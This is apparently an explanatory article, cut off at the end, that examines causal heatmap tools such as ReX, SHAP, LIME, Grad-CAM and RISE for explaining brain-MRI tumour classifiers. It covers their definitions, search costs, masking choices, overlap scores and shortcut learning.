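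This model assumes that the pixels are causally independent, meaning that changing one does not change another. *Explaining Image Classifiers*, which Chockler co-wrote, calls this assumption generally untrue in practice, because if some pixels show a cat's ear, the pixels below should show an eye. Chockler and colleagues now defend the assumption as accurate. They argue that a classifier works on data, and that covering part of a picture leaves the other pixels unchanged.

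Both accounts can be right, because an object and its image can have different causal relationships. A tumour causes the swelling around it in a patient's head, but blacking out the tumour in the image file leaves the swelling unchanged. Treating parts of the image as causally independent therefore seems right for explaining what the classifier did with the file, although the masked images are still unlike any real scan.

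### Sufficient and complete explanations

Kelly and Chockler build their definitions on this model. Let S be a set of pixels, u₀ the context in which every pixel is masked, and u₁ the context in which every pixel is visible. S is a sufficient explanation if

(M, u₀) ⊨ [S = 1](O = 1)

and no smaller part of S meets this condition. In words, restoring the pixels in S to a blank image is enough to bring back the original label. S is a complete explanation if it also meets the condition

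(M, u₁) ⊨ [S = 0](O = 0)

and no smaller part of S meets both. Masking S in the full image is then enough to change the label.

In the two-lesion scan, {A} and {B} are each a sufficient explanation. Neither is complete, because masking one lesion leaves the other visible and the label unchanged. The only complete explanation is {A, B}, which isn't a sufficient explanation in the strict sense because it contains more than is needed to produce the label.

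"Smallest" here means that no pixel can be dropped, though another sufficient set may have fewer pixels. If A covered 50 pixels and B covered 500, with every pixel needed, both would count as sufficient explanations. If the classifier gives a blank image the same label as the original, the sufficient explanation is the empty set, which is one reason "no tumour" is hard to explain.

A sufficient explanation can keep the label but lose most of the classifier's confidence. For a photograph of a washbasin, the classifier in Kelly and Chockler's study gave its label a confidence of 0.60 on the whole image and 0.04 on the sufficient set alone. With only two labels, the winning label's confidence can't drop that far unless the threshold is very low. Kelly and Chockler still let the user require a minimum confidence, set as a fraction of the original. If the original confidence is 0.98 and the fraction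 is 0.9, the explanation has to score at least 0.88.

### What Theorem 1 simplifies

None of these conditions mentions actual causes, which may seem strange for a causal explanation. The fuller definition in *Explaining Image Classifiers* does mention them. It requires at least one element of the explanation to be part of an actual cause, and checking that could mean a long search for actual causes. Theorem 1 of the same paper shows that the requirement takes care of itself under five assumptions:

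- The pixels are causally independent.
- Every combination of pixel values can occur.
- The pixels include everything that feeds directly into the label.
- Some change to the pixels would change the label.
- The explanation consists only of pixels.

Given these, it is enough to check that the set is present in the image, that it produces the label in every context, and that it is minimal. In the two-lesion scan, for example, the label stays as long as either lesion, A or B, is visible, so removing the label requires masking both. Any change that removes the label must therefore affect A, so A belongs to the actual cause {A, B} and this needs no separate check.

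The theorem can fail without independence. Suppose A depended on B, so that masking B also removed A. Masking B alone would then change the label, so B would be an actual cause by itself. Masking A alone would not change the label. A would still be enough to produce the label, but it would not be part of an actual cause.

The words "in every context" matter too, because Kelly and Chockler's basic sufficient explanation has to work only against a blank background. A classifier is called monotonic if, once a few pixels are enough for a label, adding more of the original image never changes that label. The imaginary two-lesion classifier is monotonic, but real image classifiers are not. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small part of a photograph gets the label "ladybug", as does the whole photograph, but adding 10 or 20 more pixels to the small part (the paper gives both figures) changes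 the label to a kind of newt.

With a classifier like that, a sufficient explanation may share no pixels with a set whose masking would change the label. The pixels in a heatmap could then be enough for "tumour" on a black background without having made any difference to the label of the actual scan. Kelly and Chockler offer a stricter version, in which the explanation must produce the same label on a range of backgrounds. A complete explanation also guards against the problem, since masking it must change the label.

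### How an explanation can leave out a second lesion

Suppose the tool shows the doctor {A}. The picture is correct, because those pixels are enough for the label "tumour". But a doctor who takes it for a list of everything suspicious in the scan may overlook B. *Explaining Image Classifiers* points out that images usually have several explanations and that most existing tools isolate only one, so this is likely to happen often. Its example is a cat that a classifier could recognise by its ears and nose, or by its tail and hind paws. It hardly matters which of these the tool picks for the cat, but a second lesion can change a patient's treatment, for example because several brain tumours may mean that a cancer has spread from elsewhere in the body.

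A definition that Mothilal and colleagues proposed in 2021 would avoid the omission. It requires an explanation to contain a whole actual cause in each context, so only {A, B} would explain the label. *Explaining Image Classifiers* rejects this definition using another election example, in which three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. Intuitively, any one of the votes explains the win, but the definition accepts only all three together. Although that objection is convincing for elections, the rejected definition gives a radiologist the more useful answer.

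Complete explanations, which are part of Kelly and Chockler's framework, avoid the problem, since the complete explanation here is {A, B}. A cruder check is to mask the sufficient explanation and run the classifier again. If the label is still "tumour", something else in the scan is enough for it. Neither approach can reveal a lesion that the classifier overlooks. If a third lesion were too faint to affect the label, no causal explanation of the label would include it.

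Complete explanations can also be very large. On ordinary photographs, ReX needed about 4% of the image on average to keep the label, but about 53% for a complete explanation, which also reproduces the classifier's original confidence. The proportions may differ for brain scans, but a doctor would learn little from a picture that marked half of the brain.

### The cause of the label and the cause of the disease

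A doctor can also misread an accurate explanation by taking it to be about the patient. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, gives an example. Software identifies a patient as at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an explanation tool lists low blood pressure as the main factor. The doctor concludes that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure and that treatment is urgent. This may be true, but the tool shows at most that the blood pressure reading contributed to the software's output.

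Sepsis causes low blood pressure in a patient, but in diagnostic software the order is reversed, and a low blood pressure reading causes the output "sepsis". The reading could have had exactly the same effect on the software if bleeding or a drug had lowered the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, a tumour makes some pixels in a brain scan bright, and the bright pixels make the classifier output "tumour". The explanation covers only the step from pixels to label.

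The blog post includes a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled as cancerous. ReX showed that the classifier had relied on the eyeball. The eyeball caused the label but not the cancer, so masking it in the scan might well change the label without changing the patient's condition.

### Is ReX causal while SHAP and LIME are not?

CHAI also claims that ReX is causal and that nobody should interpret the output of SHAP or LIME causally. CHAI supported Kelly and Chockler's work, so it is not neutral. ReX is based on a formal definition of a cause. But LIME and the common version of SHAP also mask parts of the image and run the classifier on the result, and each masking is an intervention in Halpern's sense. Grad-CAM would be a clearer contrast with ReX, since it doesn't alter the image.

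The tools differ in what they do with the results. SHAP estimates Shapley values, the averages that Jin and colleagues used to measure the importance of whole sequences. In the two-lesion scan, A raises the output from 0 to 1 if the tool reveals it before B and adds nothing if revealed after B, so its Shapley value is 1/2. Under the stricter classifier that needs both lesions, A adds nothing if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is again 1/2.

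LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the classifier's outputs on masked images and reports that model's weights. A straight-line fit that counts the four possible images equally gives A a weight of 1/2 under both classifiers as well. (In practice LIME gives more weight to images that resemble the original, which would change these numbers.)

| Result for the two-lesion scan | Either lesion is enough | Both lesions are needed |
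|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weight of A in an evenly weighted linear fit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility of A | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sufficient explanation | {A} or {B} | {A, B} |
| Complete explanation | {A, B} | {A, B} |

A Shapley value of 1/2 is still a causal fact, because it is the average effect of revealing A. CHAI's warning therefore seems too sweeping. But a doctor can't tell from the average whether A alone would have been enough. ReX can show this, because it tests the sufficient set on the classifier itself. Chockler and colleagues point out that LIME relies on its substitute model instead.

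That test also works with pixel rankings from tools other than ReX. Kelly and Chockler replaced ReX's ranking with those from LIME and Grad-CAM, then tested the resulting sets on the classifier. Both rankings led to valid sufficient and complete explanations, but these were larger than ReX's. With LIME's ranking, keeping the label took about 14% of the image on average, against 4% with ReX's. The size of the Grad-CAM explanations varied widely, from about 2,600 pixels on one network to more than 30,000 on another.

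ReX meets the definition only approximately. Finding exact explanations is computationally intractable for images of realistic size, so ReX guarantees that its set of pixels is enough to produce the label, but not that every pixel in the set is needed.

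## How are the responsible parts of a scan found?

Trying every set of pixels to find a sufficient explanation would take far too long. A slice of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, each either visible or masked, so the number of possible sets has almost 20,000 digits. Even checking a single candidate can take too long. One run of the classifier shows whether the candidate keeps the label, but proving that it is minimal means ruling out every smaller set inside it, and a candidate of 50 pixels contains about a million billion of these. Testing the removal of one pixel at a time is not enough, because real classifiers are not monotonic. Removing any one pixel might lose the label even though removing 20 together keeps it.

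Chockler and colleagues prove that this check is co-NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. ReX therefore only approximates the definition.

### One round on a small grid

ReX starts by cutting the image into four rectangles at random positions. It then makes a copy of the image for every combination of rectangles, keeping those visible and masking the rest, and runs the classifier on each copy. There are 14 copies to test, excluding the blank image and the original, whose label is already known.

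Suppose a slice is four pixels by four, and the classifier labels it "tumour" only when two pixels, P and Q, are both visible. The random cuts happen to run through the middle of the slice, so P falls in the top-left quarter and Q in the bottom-left quarter.

| Quarters left visible | Number of copies | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Top left and bottom left, with or without one other | 3 | "tumour" |
| Any other combination | 11 | "no tumour" |

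Next, ReX assigns each part a responsibility. It looks for the smallest combination that includes the part, keeps the label, and would lose the label if any one part were removed. The part's responsibility is 1 divided by the number of parts in that combination. Here the top-left and bottom-left quarters form a combination of two, so each gets 1/2. The quarters on the right get 0 because the label never depends on them, and ReX discards them.

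This number differs from the responsibility that Chockler and Halpern defined. Their count starts from the full image and asks how much has to change before a part becomes decisive. ReX's count starts from a blank image and asks how many parts it takes to restore the label. The two can point in opposite directions. If either of two lesions is enough for the label, each has a responsibility of 1/2 on the older count and 1 on ReX's. If the classifier needs both lesions, the values swap. A hot area on a ReX map is therefore one that does a lot to produce the label, but the label might well survive without it. (Confusingly, the pseudocode in Chockler and colleagues' paper counts masked parts, as the older formula does. Their definition and their worked example use the newer count.)

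ReX now cuts each surviving quarter into its four pixels. It tests the combinations of pixels in the top-left quarter while keeping the bottom-left quarter visible, because no copy would keep the label without Q. Only the copies that show P keep the label, so P gets a responsibility of 1 and its three neighbours get 0. ReX then keeps the top-left quarter visible and finds Q in the same way. The whole search takes 42 runs of the classifier, whereas trying every set of pixels would take more than 65,000.

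On a real image, ReX stops cutting when a part has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility.

### From one round to an explanation

The result of a round depends on where the cuts fall. If they divide a tumour in the middle of the slice into four pieces, and the classifier needs all four, every part gets the same responsibility and the round doesn't distinguish between them. ReX therefore starts again from new random cuts, 20 times by default. In each round, it divides a part's responsibility evenly among the part's pixels. The pixels' totals over all the rounds form the heatmap, which Chockler and colleagues call a responsibility map.

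One example is a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it. After one round, the map is crude. Further rounds produce two peaks, one on each side of the person, and by round 100 the peak around the rear tyre dominates. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, originally developed the method for partly hidden objects like this bus because existing tools handled them badly.

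To extract an explanation, ReX ranks the pixels by their totals. It starts from a fully masked image, restores pixels from the highest-ranked down, and stops as soon as the classifier gives the original label. On the small grid, restoring P doesn't change the label and then restoring Q brings back "tumour", so the explanation is {P, Q}. The method is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders a choice, so a useless pixel restored early stays in the explanation.

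The shortcut also relies on the most responsible pixels lying inside the most responsible parts. Chockler and colleagues concede that this could fail, for instance on images altered to fool a classifier, but say they do not see this in practice. Their experiments used everyday photographs.

Some of ReX's explanations of brain scans end in a straight line that cuts through the tumour, though no tumour has an edge like that. *MRxaI* attributes the lines to how ReX searched the responsibility map in that study. ReX placed a square over the area of highest responsibility, then moved or resized it until the pixels inside contained an explanation. The search stops once the square covers enough of the tumour to produce the label, which leaves the rest of the tumour outside. A straight edge suggests that a better explanation may extend further in that direction, and a doctor should not read it as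 the border of the tumour.

### What the search costs

Chockler and colleagues give the number of times that ReX runs the classifier as

O(2^*s* *nN*)

Here *s* is the number of parts in each cut, *n* is the number of pixels in the image and *N* is the number of random starts. The O means that the number of runs grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets. With four parts, 2^*s* is 16. Eight parts would raise it to 256 without making the map any finer, because ReX keeps cutting the parts that matter.

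For a slice of 256 by 256 pixels and 20 starts, the expression comes to about 21 million in the worst case, where ReX has to cut the whole image down to single pixels. By default, ReX follows up at each stage only the smallest combination that keeps the label, and *MRxaI* reports an average of about 2,000 masked copies per brain slice. On photographs, with a powerful graphics processor, Chockler and colleagues measured about four seconds for a ReX map and six seconds including the explanation. LIME's map also took about four seconds and RISE's about ten, while Grad-CAM's was almost immediate.

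The drawback of this saving is that, when a patient has two lesions, a round that follows only the smallest successful combination tends to narrow to one of them. The other appears on the map only if a different random start leads to it.

### Several explanations of one image

If enough starts do lead there, the map has a second peak, and ReX can extract a second explanation from it. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, built an extension called MultEX to do this. It searches a single responsibility map for several sets of pixels that each produce the label alone, and the user decides whether the sets may overlap. For example, the map for a photograph of a starfish had four peaks, with an explanation at each.

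Multiple explanations of the same image can reveal faults in a classifier that a single explanation could miss. In a photograph that a classifier labelled "racket", MultEX found two explanations that included part of a tennis racket. A third consisted of part of the player's shorts, and the classifier gave it slightly higher confidence (0.25 against about 0.23).

MultEX isn't guaranteed to find every explanation. Finding a second explanation is no easier in theory than finding the first, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the size of the image. So a doctor who sees two marked areas can't rule out a third.

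This may matter less for brain tumours than for photographs. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) state in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that multiple explanations do not occur in their two datasets, one of which consists of brain slices from 110 patients with lower-grade gliomas. But a glioma usually forms a single mass, so scans of patients whose cancer has spread to several places in the brain would be a much better test.

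### From pixels to voxels

A radiologist follows an abnormality through the whole stack of slices, and some classifiers also take the whole scan at once. *3D ReX* (Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to these classifiers. The tool cuts the scan into boxes of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. In each step, it picks two of the three axes at random and cuts across each, which gives four boxes. Cutting across all three axes would give eight boxes and up to 256 combinations to test. The rest works much as in two dimensions.

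Navaratnarajah and colleagues tried the tool on a classifier that distinguishes stroke patients from healthy people. Strokes suit such a test because they leave a lesion in a definite place, which experts can outline for comparison. The data were T1-weighted scans of 655 stroke patients from the ATLAS collection and 581 healthy people from the IXI collection. The researchers aligned all the scans to one template, removed the skull and reduced the images to a common size. They used 90% of the scans for training and validation. The classifier was right on 97% of the remaining 124.

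They then ran 3D ReX with three replacements for the masked voxels. With zeros, the explanations lay close to the stroke lesion or overlapped it. With patches from a healthy person's scan, the explanations were in a different part of the brain. With the average brightness of the stroke patients' scans, the tool produced nothing interpretable.

These findings are tentative. The paper shows an example from only one patient and does not report how often the explanations overlapped the lesion, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues say that a large-scale evaluation is still to come. They suggest that the healthy patches may have revealed a more complex set of brain regions behind the classifier's decisions. However, every stroke scan came from one collection and every healthy scan from the other, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the collection, for example from differences between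 scanners. Aligning the scans matches the brains' positions but does not remove such differences, so the experiment cannot show whether the classifier used real signs of stroke or a shortcut of this kind.

### How the other tools build their maps

Grad-CAM calculates which parts of the scan matter without masking any of them. It takes the grids of numbers that the network's last convolutional layer produces for the scan, and calculates how much the score for "tumour" would rise if each value in them rose slightly. The average of these effects over a grid is the grid's weight. Grad-CAM multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the resulting map to the size of the scan. This takes one backward pass through the network but requires access to its internals. The main setting is which layer to use. The last convolutional layer is often very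 coarse, and *MRxaI* cites a brain MRI model in which it measured only 3 by 3 by 3 for a scan of 120 by 120 by 120, so each cell represented 64,000 voxels. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, have no such layer. For one of these, Asare had to use the output of the second-to-last block, because the label does not depend on the final block's patch values and Grad-CAM would have found no effect there.

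LIME first runs a segmentation algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels into segments. It then masks random selections of segments, records the classifier's score for each copy and fits a simple formula to the results. *The Query Channel* (2026) gives the form that LIME shares with one version of SHAP:

score ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ

Each *z* is 1 if its segment is visible and 0 if not, and the weights *w* become the heatmap. LIME uses only the scores, but the user must choose the segmentation, the replacement for masked segments and the number of copies (1,000 by default, though Asare used 300). The defaults suit photographs better than brain scans. *MRxaI* found about 40 segments per brain slice, most of them larger than the relevant anatomy and unrelated to it. By default, LIME also fills each masked segment with its own average brightness, which changes little in an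 image as uniform as a brain scan. LIME never subdivides its segments, so a poor initial segmentation spoils the whole map.

SHAP estimates the Shapley value of each part. An exact calculation for *F* pixels would require 2^*F* masked copies, so SHAP is a family of approximations that need different inputs. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of formula as LIME and needs only the scores. The version in *MRxaI* works on groups of pixels and blurs the hidden ones. The user has to set the size of the blur, and no single size worked well for every scan. For some scans, no blurred copy changed the label, so the heatmap was all zeros. Asare used a third version, GradientExplainer, which needs the network's gradients and a set of background images, in this case 50 from the training data. A hospital can't use that version on a product whose maker keeps the network secret, even though people often describe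 SHAP as a black-box tool.

RISE covers the image with random masks and gives each pixel credit for the scores it was present for. It creates a mask by switching the cells of a coarse grid on or off at random and enlarging the grid with soft edges, so a pixel's visibility *m* can be anything from 0 to 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the formula, which for *K* masks is

importance of pixel *i* = (1 / *Kp*) × Σ (score with mask *k*) × *m*ᵢ(*k*)

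where *p* is the chance that a pixel is visible. RISE needs only the scores, and its main settings are the number and size of the masks. These matter a great deal on brain scans. In *MRxaI*, each of the 2,000 masks hid only about a tenth of the slice, and 77% of the copies kept the label "tumour". When most masks make no difference, the average can hardly separate important pixels from unimportant ones. The masks also happened to leave the front of the head almost untouched, so RISE often marked the front of the head as important.

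### A masked scan is unlike any real scan

All these tools except Grad-CAM run the classifier on altered images of a kind it wasn't trained on. An explanation may therefore accurately describe how the classifier handles altered images but give the doctor little information about how it handles unaltered scans.

ReX's developers Kelly, Chanchal and Blake accept in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) that virtually every copy ReX makes is outside the range of the classifier's training data. But they say that classifiers still label these copies sensibly, and that the resulting explanations almost always lie inside or overlap the outline a person drew around the object.

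Their answer is more convincing for the photographs in their study than for brain scans. Their classifiers chose among 1,000 labels, so a few visible pixels are very unlikely to produce "peacock" by accident. A tumour classifier has only two labels and must give one of them to every image, however strange, so an output of "tumour" is much weaker evidence that it recognised anything. Overlap with human outlines shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the classifier's reasoning.

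Chockler and colleagues offer another defence, arguing that a photograph with a patch over it is a valid image because a real object could have stood in front of the subject. Nothing can stand in front of a brain in an MRI scanner in that way, so this argument doesn't carry over well to scans.

Masking is still useful despite this objection, because each masked copy tests how the classifier behaves. But the result always depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. Replacing them with zeros shows which pixels produce "tumour" when the rest of the image is blank, while replacing them with healthy tissue shows which pixels produce it in an otherwise normal brain. A doctor would probably assume that either explanation describes an otherwise normal brain.

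### What to put in place of the hidden pixels

By default, ReX masks parts of a scan with the value zero. It does this after the software has rescaled the image for the classifier, so zero may not be black. If the rescaling subtracts the average brightness, zero is a medium grey. In the stroke test, brightness ran from 0 to 1, so zero was the darkest value. Computed tomography (CT), which builds its images from X-rays, offers a more natural choice because its brightness scale has a fixed value for air. Ordinary MRI has no such fixed scale. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses the CT value for air but still warns that the masked scans may be unlike the training data.

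Whatever constant value is used as the replacement, an important region can score low if its brightness already matches that value. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points this out in a study of flood detection in radar images. If the replacement is black, masking the dark, dead core of a tumour changes almost nothing, so the tool may identify only the bright ring around it as responsible.

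The average brightness was the choice that failed in the stroke test, although it might seem more neutral than black. The paper does not explain why it failed, and it might do better with a different classifier.

Blurring removes detail but keeps the broad pattern of light and dark. It avoids hard edges but may not hide a large bright tumour, which can remain visible as a smudge. Navaratnarajah and colleagues cite Uzunova and colleagues (2019) and Lenis and colleagues (2020), who judged constant values, noise and blurring unsuitable for medical images.

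Both of those studies used generated tissue instead. In inpainting, a second model fills the hidden area with what it predicts should be there, ideally healthy brain. The best evidence for this approach comes from *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). They generated a healthy version of each diseased image and compared it as a reference with zeros, blurred images and random noise. On three medical datasets, the healthy versions led to more faithful heatmaps. However, they tested this with Integrated Gradients, which gradually changes the reference into the real image and adds up the effects on the score. Masking tools switch areas on and off, so they may not benefit as much.

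Generated tissue also adds a second neural network that nobody can interpret. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues raise this problem about generated medical images in general, because it becomes hard to tell whether a result reflects the classifier or the generator. If the generator leaves a trace of the tumour in the filled area, or adds something that the classifier mistakes for one, the explanation will be wrong and the error won't be visible in the picture. Patches from a real healthy scan avoid the generator but may not fit the patient's anatomy.

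Vision transformers can process a scan with parts left out, so nothing has to replace them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, compares black, white and minimum-brightness masking with attention masking, which removes the chosen patches from the network's calculation. Attention masking requires access to the network's internals, so a black-box tool cannot use it.

With ReX, a hospital could at least run the tool with two or three replacements and compare the results. In the stroke test, that comparison showed that the explanation moved to another part of the brain. Computing time would double or triple, which for a single slice would mean seconds.

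## Do the explanations show what the classifier used, and is it the tumour?

If the heatmap for a "tumour" label marks an eyeball, the doctor can't tell from the heatmap whether the tool marked the wrong place or the classifier used the eyeball.

| What the classifier used | Heatmap marks the tumour | Heatmap marks an eyeball |
|---|---|---|
| The tumour | Faithful and plausible | Neither faithful nor plausible |
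| An eyeball | Plausible but not faithful | Faithful but not plausible |

A radiologist can tell from the picture whether the explanation highlights the tumour, but not whether it shows what the classifier used. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, point out that unless we know independently what the model relied on, we can't distinguish a wrong explanation from an accurate one of a model that used a shortcut.

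Many researchers still judge explanations by how they look. Zeineldin, Karar and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability of deep neural networks for MRI analysis of brain tumors*, ran seven heatmap methods on a classifier that graded gliomas. They preferred SmoothGrad because its maps seemed to highlight the features that matter for grading. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes a brain-tumour classifier whose developers explained its outputs with SHAP and LIME but did not validate the explanations.

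### How well the explanations match the tumour

*MRxaI*, the most detailed comparison of ReX with other tools on brain tumours, comes from Chockler's group, which also makes ReX. The group posted it as a preprint in 2023 and published it in the proceedings of a workshop in Bologna in October 2025.

The scans came from 110 patients with lower-grade gliomas at five US institutions. Each patient had between 20 and 88 slices, for a total of 3,929. The annotations were a radiologist's outlines of the tumours on the FLAIR images. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with an accuracy of about 91%.

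Of the 3,929 slices, 1,370 showed a tumour. The researchers left out the 118 tumour slices that the classifier had labelled "no tumour", leaving 1,252 correct "tumour" labels to explain. They also left out every slice without a tumour, including any that the classifier had wrongly labelled "tumour". The study therefore can't show whether an explanation would help a doctor recognise a false alarm.

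ReX and LIME each supply a definite set of pixels. For SHAP, RISE and Grad-CAM, the researchers restored pixels in the order of the heatmap's ranking until the classifier gave the label "tumour". They then compared each set with the annotation using the Dice coefficient:

DC = 2 × (pixels in both) / (pixels in the explanation + pixels in the annotation)

It is 1 if the two areas are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The researchers also devised a penalised Dice coefficient, which takes size and distance into account, and counted the separate areas in each explanation. The averages in the preprint are:

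| Tool | Dice | Penalised Dice | Separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.41 | 9.08 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 0.33 | 11.96 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.41 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.64 |

*Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) is a later version, which one of its authors lists as the workshop paper. It reports the same Dice scores for ReX and Grad-CAM as the earlier version, and adds a sixth tool, Integrated Gradients, and two more measures of agreement with the annotation.

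The preprint says in one place that ReX performs as well as Grad-CAM and in another that ReX performs better. The later abstract calls the two comparable, which seems the safer reading. Both tools' Dice scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2, more than twice the difference between their averages, so Grad-CAM probably matched the annotation better on many individual slices.

The ranking comes from one dataset and one classifier. The researchers kept every tool at its default settings, except that they allowed 2,000 masked copies for tools that use them. They argue that a hospital wouldn't know the right settings in advance, and that tuning the tools to one dataset might make them worse on others. This is a reasonable test of what a hospital would get without tuning, but it doesn't show how well each method can perform. The abstract of the intermediate preprint, also called *Explainable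 AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs*, limits its conclusion about black-box tools to their default settings. In *MRxaI*, the researchers also expect Grad-CAM to improve significantly with a better classifier, so ReX may not keep its lead.

### What the overlap scores measure

The penalised Dice coefficient is the average of three numbers:

PDC = (*d* + *r* + DC) / 3

Here *d* is 1 − *E*/*E*ₘₐₓ, where *E* is the distance between the centres of the explanation and the annotation, and *E*ₘₐₓ is the greatest possible distance. The preprint's text describes *d* as 0 when the centres coincide, but the formula gives 1. The formula must be what was intended, because otherwise a perfect match could not score 1.

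The number *r* is the smaller area divided by the larger one. Users can multiply it by one weight to penalise explanations that are too small and by another to penalise those that are too big, but both weights were 1 in the study. If an explanation has several separate areas, its score is the average of the scores for those areas.

Here are four possible explanations of a slice with a tumour of 400 pixels:

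| Explanation | *d* | *r* | DC | PDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pixels inside the tumour, with the same centre | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 50 pixels inside the tumour, with the same centre | 1 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 200 pixels on an eyeball, half the maximum distance away | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 400 pixels around the same eyeball | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The 200-pixel explanation on the eyeball misses the tumour completely but still scores 0.33, the average for RISE and SHAP. Enlarging it to the size of the tumour raises the score to 0.50, which is higher than both Grad-CAM's average and the score of the 50-pixel explanation that lies wholly inside the tumour. We therefore can't tell from a penalised Dice score whether an explanation touched the tumour. The researchers accept that the measure needs validation in the clinic and plan to compare it with clinicians' assessments.

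The ordinary Dice coefficient at least gives every complete miss a 0, but it is an odd measure for a tool that looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the label. If a classifier needs only 50 of a tumour's 400 pixels, the best possible sufficient explanation gets a Dice score of 0.22.

ReX's average of 0.42 is hard to interpret for the same reason. An explanation would score 0.42 if it lay entirely inside the tumour and covered about 27% of it. A set of explanations would also average 0.42 if 42% of them matched the tumour perfectly and the rest missed it. These two cases would mean very different things to a doctor. The share of each explanation that lies inside the tumour would be more informative.

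Both scores rank the tools by how closely their explanations match a radiologist's outline, and neither measures faithfulness to the classifier. *MRxaI* explicitly assumes that a better explanation is one closer to the clinician's. It also notes that every tool's set of pixels was enough for the classifier to answer "tumour". By that test all five tools succeeded, including RISE, which had a Dice score of 0.10.

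The preprint defends this assumption by arguing that because the classifier was trained on single slices and not whole scans, it was "forced to ignore" distant signs of a tumour and to focus on the bright tumour pixels. But training only rewards correct labels, so a network will use anything in the slice that helps it predict them. In some of the preprint's own examples, the classifier treated eyeballs as signs of cancer.

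### Where each tool went wrong

RISE had the lowest Dice score because its masks hid too little of each slice, so some explanations filled most of the image. Such an explanation can contain the entire tumour and still have a Dice score near 0. RISE also tended to mark the front of the head. *MRxaI* predicts that this would change with a different set of random masks, which would mean that the tendency came from RISE and not from the classifier.

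SHAP usually included the tumour, but among a dozen areas scattered over the slice. A radiologist would have to check each one.

LIME scored lower because its segments were too large. All the tools did poorly on irregular tumours, but LIME occasionally traced part of a complicated outline when the edge of a segment happened to follow it.

Grad-CAM often marked the tumour but also marked unrelated parts of the head, particularly along the gap between brain and skull. It seldom marked anything outside the head. Its nine areas per slice tend to lie close together and draw the eye to one region, so they look better on the screen than in the table.

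ReX usually produced a single area that at least partly overlapped the tumour. Its typical faults were cutting off part of a tumour with a straight edge and highlighting the eyeballs. The study treats a single area as ideal, which suits gliomas but not cancer that has spread to several parts of the brain.

### The eyeball

*MRxaI* suggests that eyeballs confuse the classifier because their edges are sharp, as tumour edges often are. This is plausible, but the preprint doesn't test it.

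If an eyeball alone is enough to make the classifier output "tumour", the classifier is at fault, and ReX has found the fault. An overlap score still counts ReX's explanation as a failure because it highlights the eyeball. ReX's developers could have presented these cases as successes.

ReX's explanations show that the eyeball is enough for the "tumour" label when the rest of the image is blank, but they don't prove that it mattered in the original slice. The next step is to mask only the eyeballs and run the classifier again. If the label changes to "no tumour", the classifier depended on them. If the label stays the same, something else in the slice is also enough, possibly the tumour itself.

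A hospital can also check how serious this fault is without an explanation tool, by comparing the classifier's false-alarm rates on healthy slices with and without eyes. If eyes alone were enough for a "tumour" label in an ordinary slice, the classifier would raise false alarms on healthy slices that show them. A classifier with an accuracy of about 91% probably doesn't label every slice with an eye as "tumour", so the eyeball may only matter in combination with something else.

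The usual way to stop a classifier from using the eyeballs is skull stripping, in which software removes the skull, scalp and eyes from the scan. Navaratnarajah and colleagues did this before training their stroke classifier. However, the software can cut away part of a tumour at the surface of the brain, and it leaves a sharp artificial edge that a network might also learn to use. Adding skull stripping to a finished product whose classifier was trained on whole heads would also require retraining the classifier.

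### Shortcuts that have no location

Researchers often call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* (Wallis and Buvat, 2022) reported the problem in a public dataset.

Eyeballs are an easy shortcut to spot because they are in one place, but other shortcuts affect the whole image. *MRxaI* warns that a network trained on images from a single scanner may learn features of the instrument, and that the scan settings can also influence what it learns. This could easily happen with tumours. Nearly all the tumour-free images in Asare's original test folder came from a single source, so a network could label them correctly by recognising the source instead of the absence of a tumour. The stroke experiment with 3D ReX has a similar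 weakness.

A heatmap is poorly suited to exposing this kind of shortcut. A classifier that relies on the grain or contrast of the whole image isn't using any particular spot, but the tool will still rank some pixels highest. Those pixels might even lie on the tumour, because masking a large bright area changes the image's contrast more than masking a small dark one. A sensible-looking heatmap therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, and testing the classifier on scans from another hospital is a better check.

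Explanations can still help developers find some shortcuts early. *Implementation of model explainability for a basic brain tumor detection* describes a network that classified slices as showing one of two types of tumour or no tumour. Its developers found that explanations helped them identify possible bias and choose suitable training data.

### Tests where the right answer is known

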